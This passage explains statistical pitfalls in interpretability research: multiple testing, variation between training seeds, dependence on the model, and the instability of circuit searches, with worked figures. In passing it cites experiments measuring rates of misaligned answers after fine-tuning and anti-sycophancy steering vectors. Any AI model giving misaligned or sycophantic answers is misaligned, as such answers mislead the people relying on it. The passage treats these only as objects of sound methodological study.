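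A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would almost eliminate false positives, but it would reduce power from 80% to about 25%, so researchers would miss seven or eight of the 10 specific directions. Repeating the study on new questions for the positive candidates is often better. If the second study has the same power and a candidate must have an interval above zero in both studies, the share of positive results that are false falls from 22% to about 1% at 80% power, and from 54% to about 13% at 19% power.

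John Ioannidis made the base-rate argument famous in 2005, when he used it to claim that most published research findings are false. In his reply to Lakens, Gelman calls the logic clear but warns that the argument relies on very strong assumptions. One is that every candidate has either a real effect or none, but many directions probably have a small D that is neither zero nor important. Another is the base rate, which nobody knows for interpretability. It is presumably higher for a direction researchers chose because of earlier evidence than for one of thousands they scanned automatically. The calculation is more useful for showing how the reliability of a positive result depends on these quantities than for estimating how much of the literature is correct.

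### Many prompts cannot replace several training runs

The second study removes false positives only if it repeats any random step that might have produced the first result. When researchers ablate a direction in a finished model, new prompts are enough for a claim about that model. When the intervention acts during training, as in Nadaf's projection experiment, each condition produces a separate model, and some of the difference may come from random variation between training runs.

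A training run depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. A random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Suppose that repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds changes the rate of misaligned answers with a standard deviation of 5 points. With R independent runs per condition, the runs alone give D a standard error of

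√(5²/R + 5²/R)

With one run each, the standard error is 7.1 points, so the 95% interval would extend about 14 points to either side even with an unlimited number of prompts. More prompts allow a more precise measurement of each model, but they don't show whether another run would have produced a similar one. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 3.2 points. Researchers would have to estimate the variation between runs from those 10 runs, so the multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96, and the interval extends about 7.3 points to either side. Using the same seeds for the target and the control can narrow the interval further if runs with the same seed tend to turn out alike.

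As with a single control draw, researchers cannot estimate the variation between runs from one run per condition, and resampling the prompts does not capture it. With one run per condition, the interval around Nadaf's difference of 27.5 points would include zero only if the standard deviation between runs were about 10 points or more. A D of 8 points is less trustworthy because much less variation would bring its interval to zero.

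The narrative study's 100 seeds control how one finished model samples its stories. They are useful for estimating the average effect in that model, but "seed" here does not mean a separate training run.

Repeating an experiment with new training seeds shows whether the result depends on randomness in training. Using a new fine-tuning dataset shows whether it depends on the particular examples, and using a new model shows whether it depends on the architecture or pretraining. Each kind of repetition has its own unit of analysis, so ten seeds on one dataset are still a sample of one for judging whether the result holds across datasets.

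The narrative study's pilot shows how much a result can depend on the model. A probe predicted the next social event about as well in Gemma as in OLMo, but steering failed in Gemma. At strength 8, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, by 11.7 and 13.9 points, and most of the stories became degenerate. The researchers then chose OLMo for the main experiment partly because steering had worked there, so the positive result in OLMo was subject to selection. The anti-sycophancy vectors tested by Luo and colleagues also failed the complete specificity rule in all three models on new data.

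With only two or three models, researchers can barely estimate how much D varies between models. They can report D for each one and limit the claim to the models they tested. A confidence interval for the average over those models does not apply to other models.

### Would new data select the same components?

A result can also depend on the data used to find the component. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied this for circuits, which are small networks of connections inside a model that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much the output changes when they replace the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt. They average these estimates over a dataset and keep the most important connections.

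Méloux and colleagues repeated this search in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, on three simple language tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. When they resampled the examples, the average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

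Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is surprising because two fresh datasets should differ about as much as two resamples of the same size. The averages are not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase one of the tasks. They interpret the pattern as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On a task about identifying the recipient of an object, one combination found nine connections, only one of which was among the six in the most typical circuit (an overlap of 0.071). The lowest overlap with the typical circuit was 0.086 on a task about comparing years and 0.531 on subject-verb agreement, so the instability depends on the task.

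In the recipient task, the nine-connection circuit and the typical one each gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, so it was not possible to tell from performance which circuit was right. Neither described the model well, and the search might be more stable where it finds an accurate circuit.

The instability comes from several stages. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With 100 such inputs, the standard error of the average would be only about 5% of the average, so this variation alone need not cause much instability. But most searches use faster approximations of the effects, and the standard deviation of these approximations often exceeded their average. The final selection then keeps or drops each connection based on its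 score, so a small change in score can determine whether a connection is included. Weighting the connections by importance might reveal a stable core, which the overlap measure would miss because it counts all connections equally.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Few studies test their causal claims for sensitivity of any kind. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found a partial sensitivity analysis in only three. They chose the papers to cover different methods, not at random.

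An unstable search does not invalidate the estimate of D for the components it selected, as long as researchers estimate D on separate data, as Huang did. To calculate a confidence interval for a broader claim about whatever components the method selects, researchers have to repeat the entire search on each resample and measure D for the newly selected components on data left out of that search.
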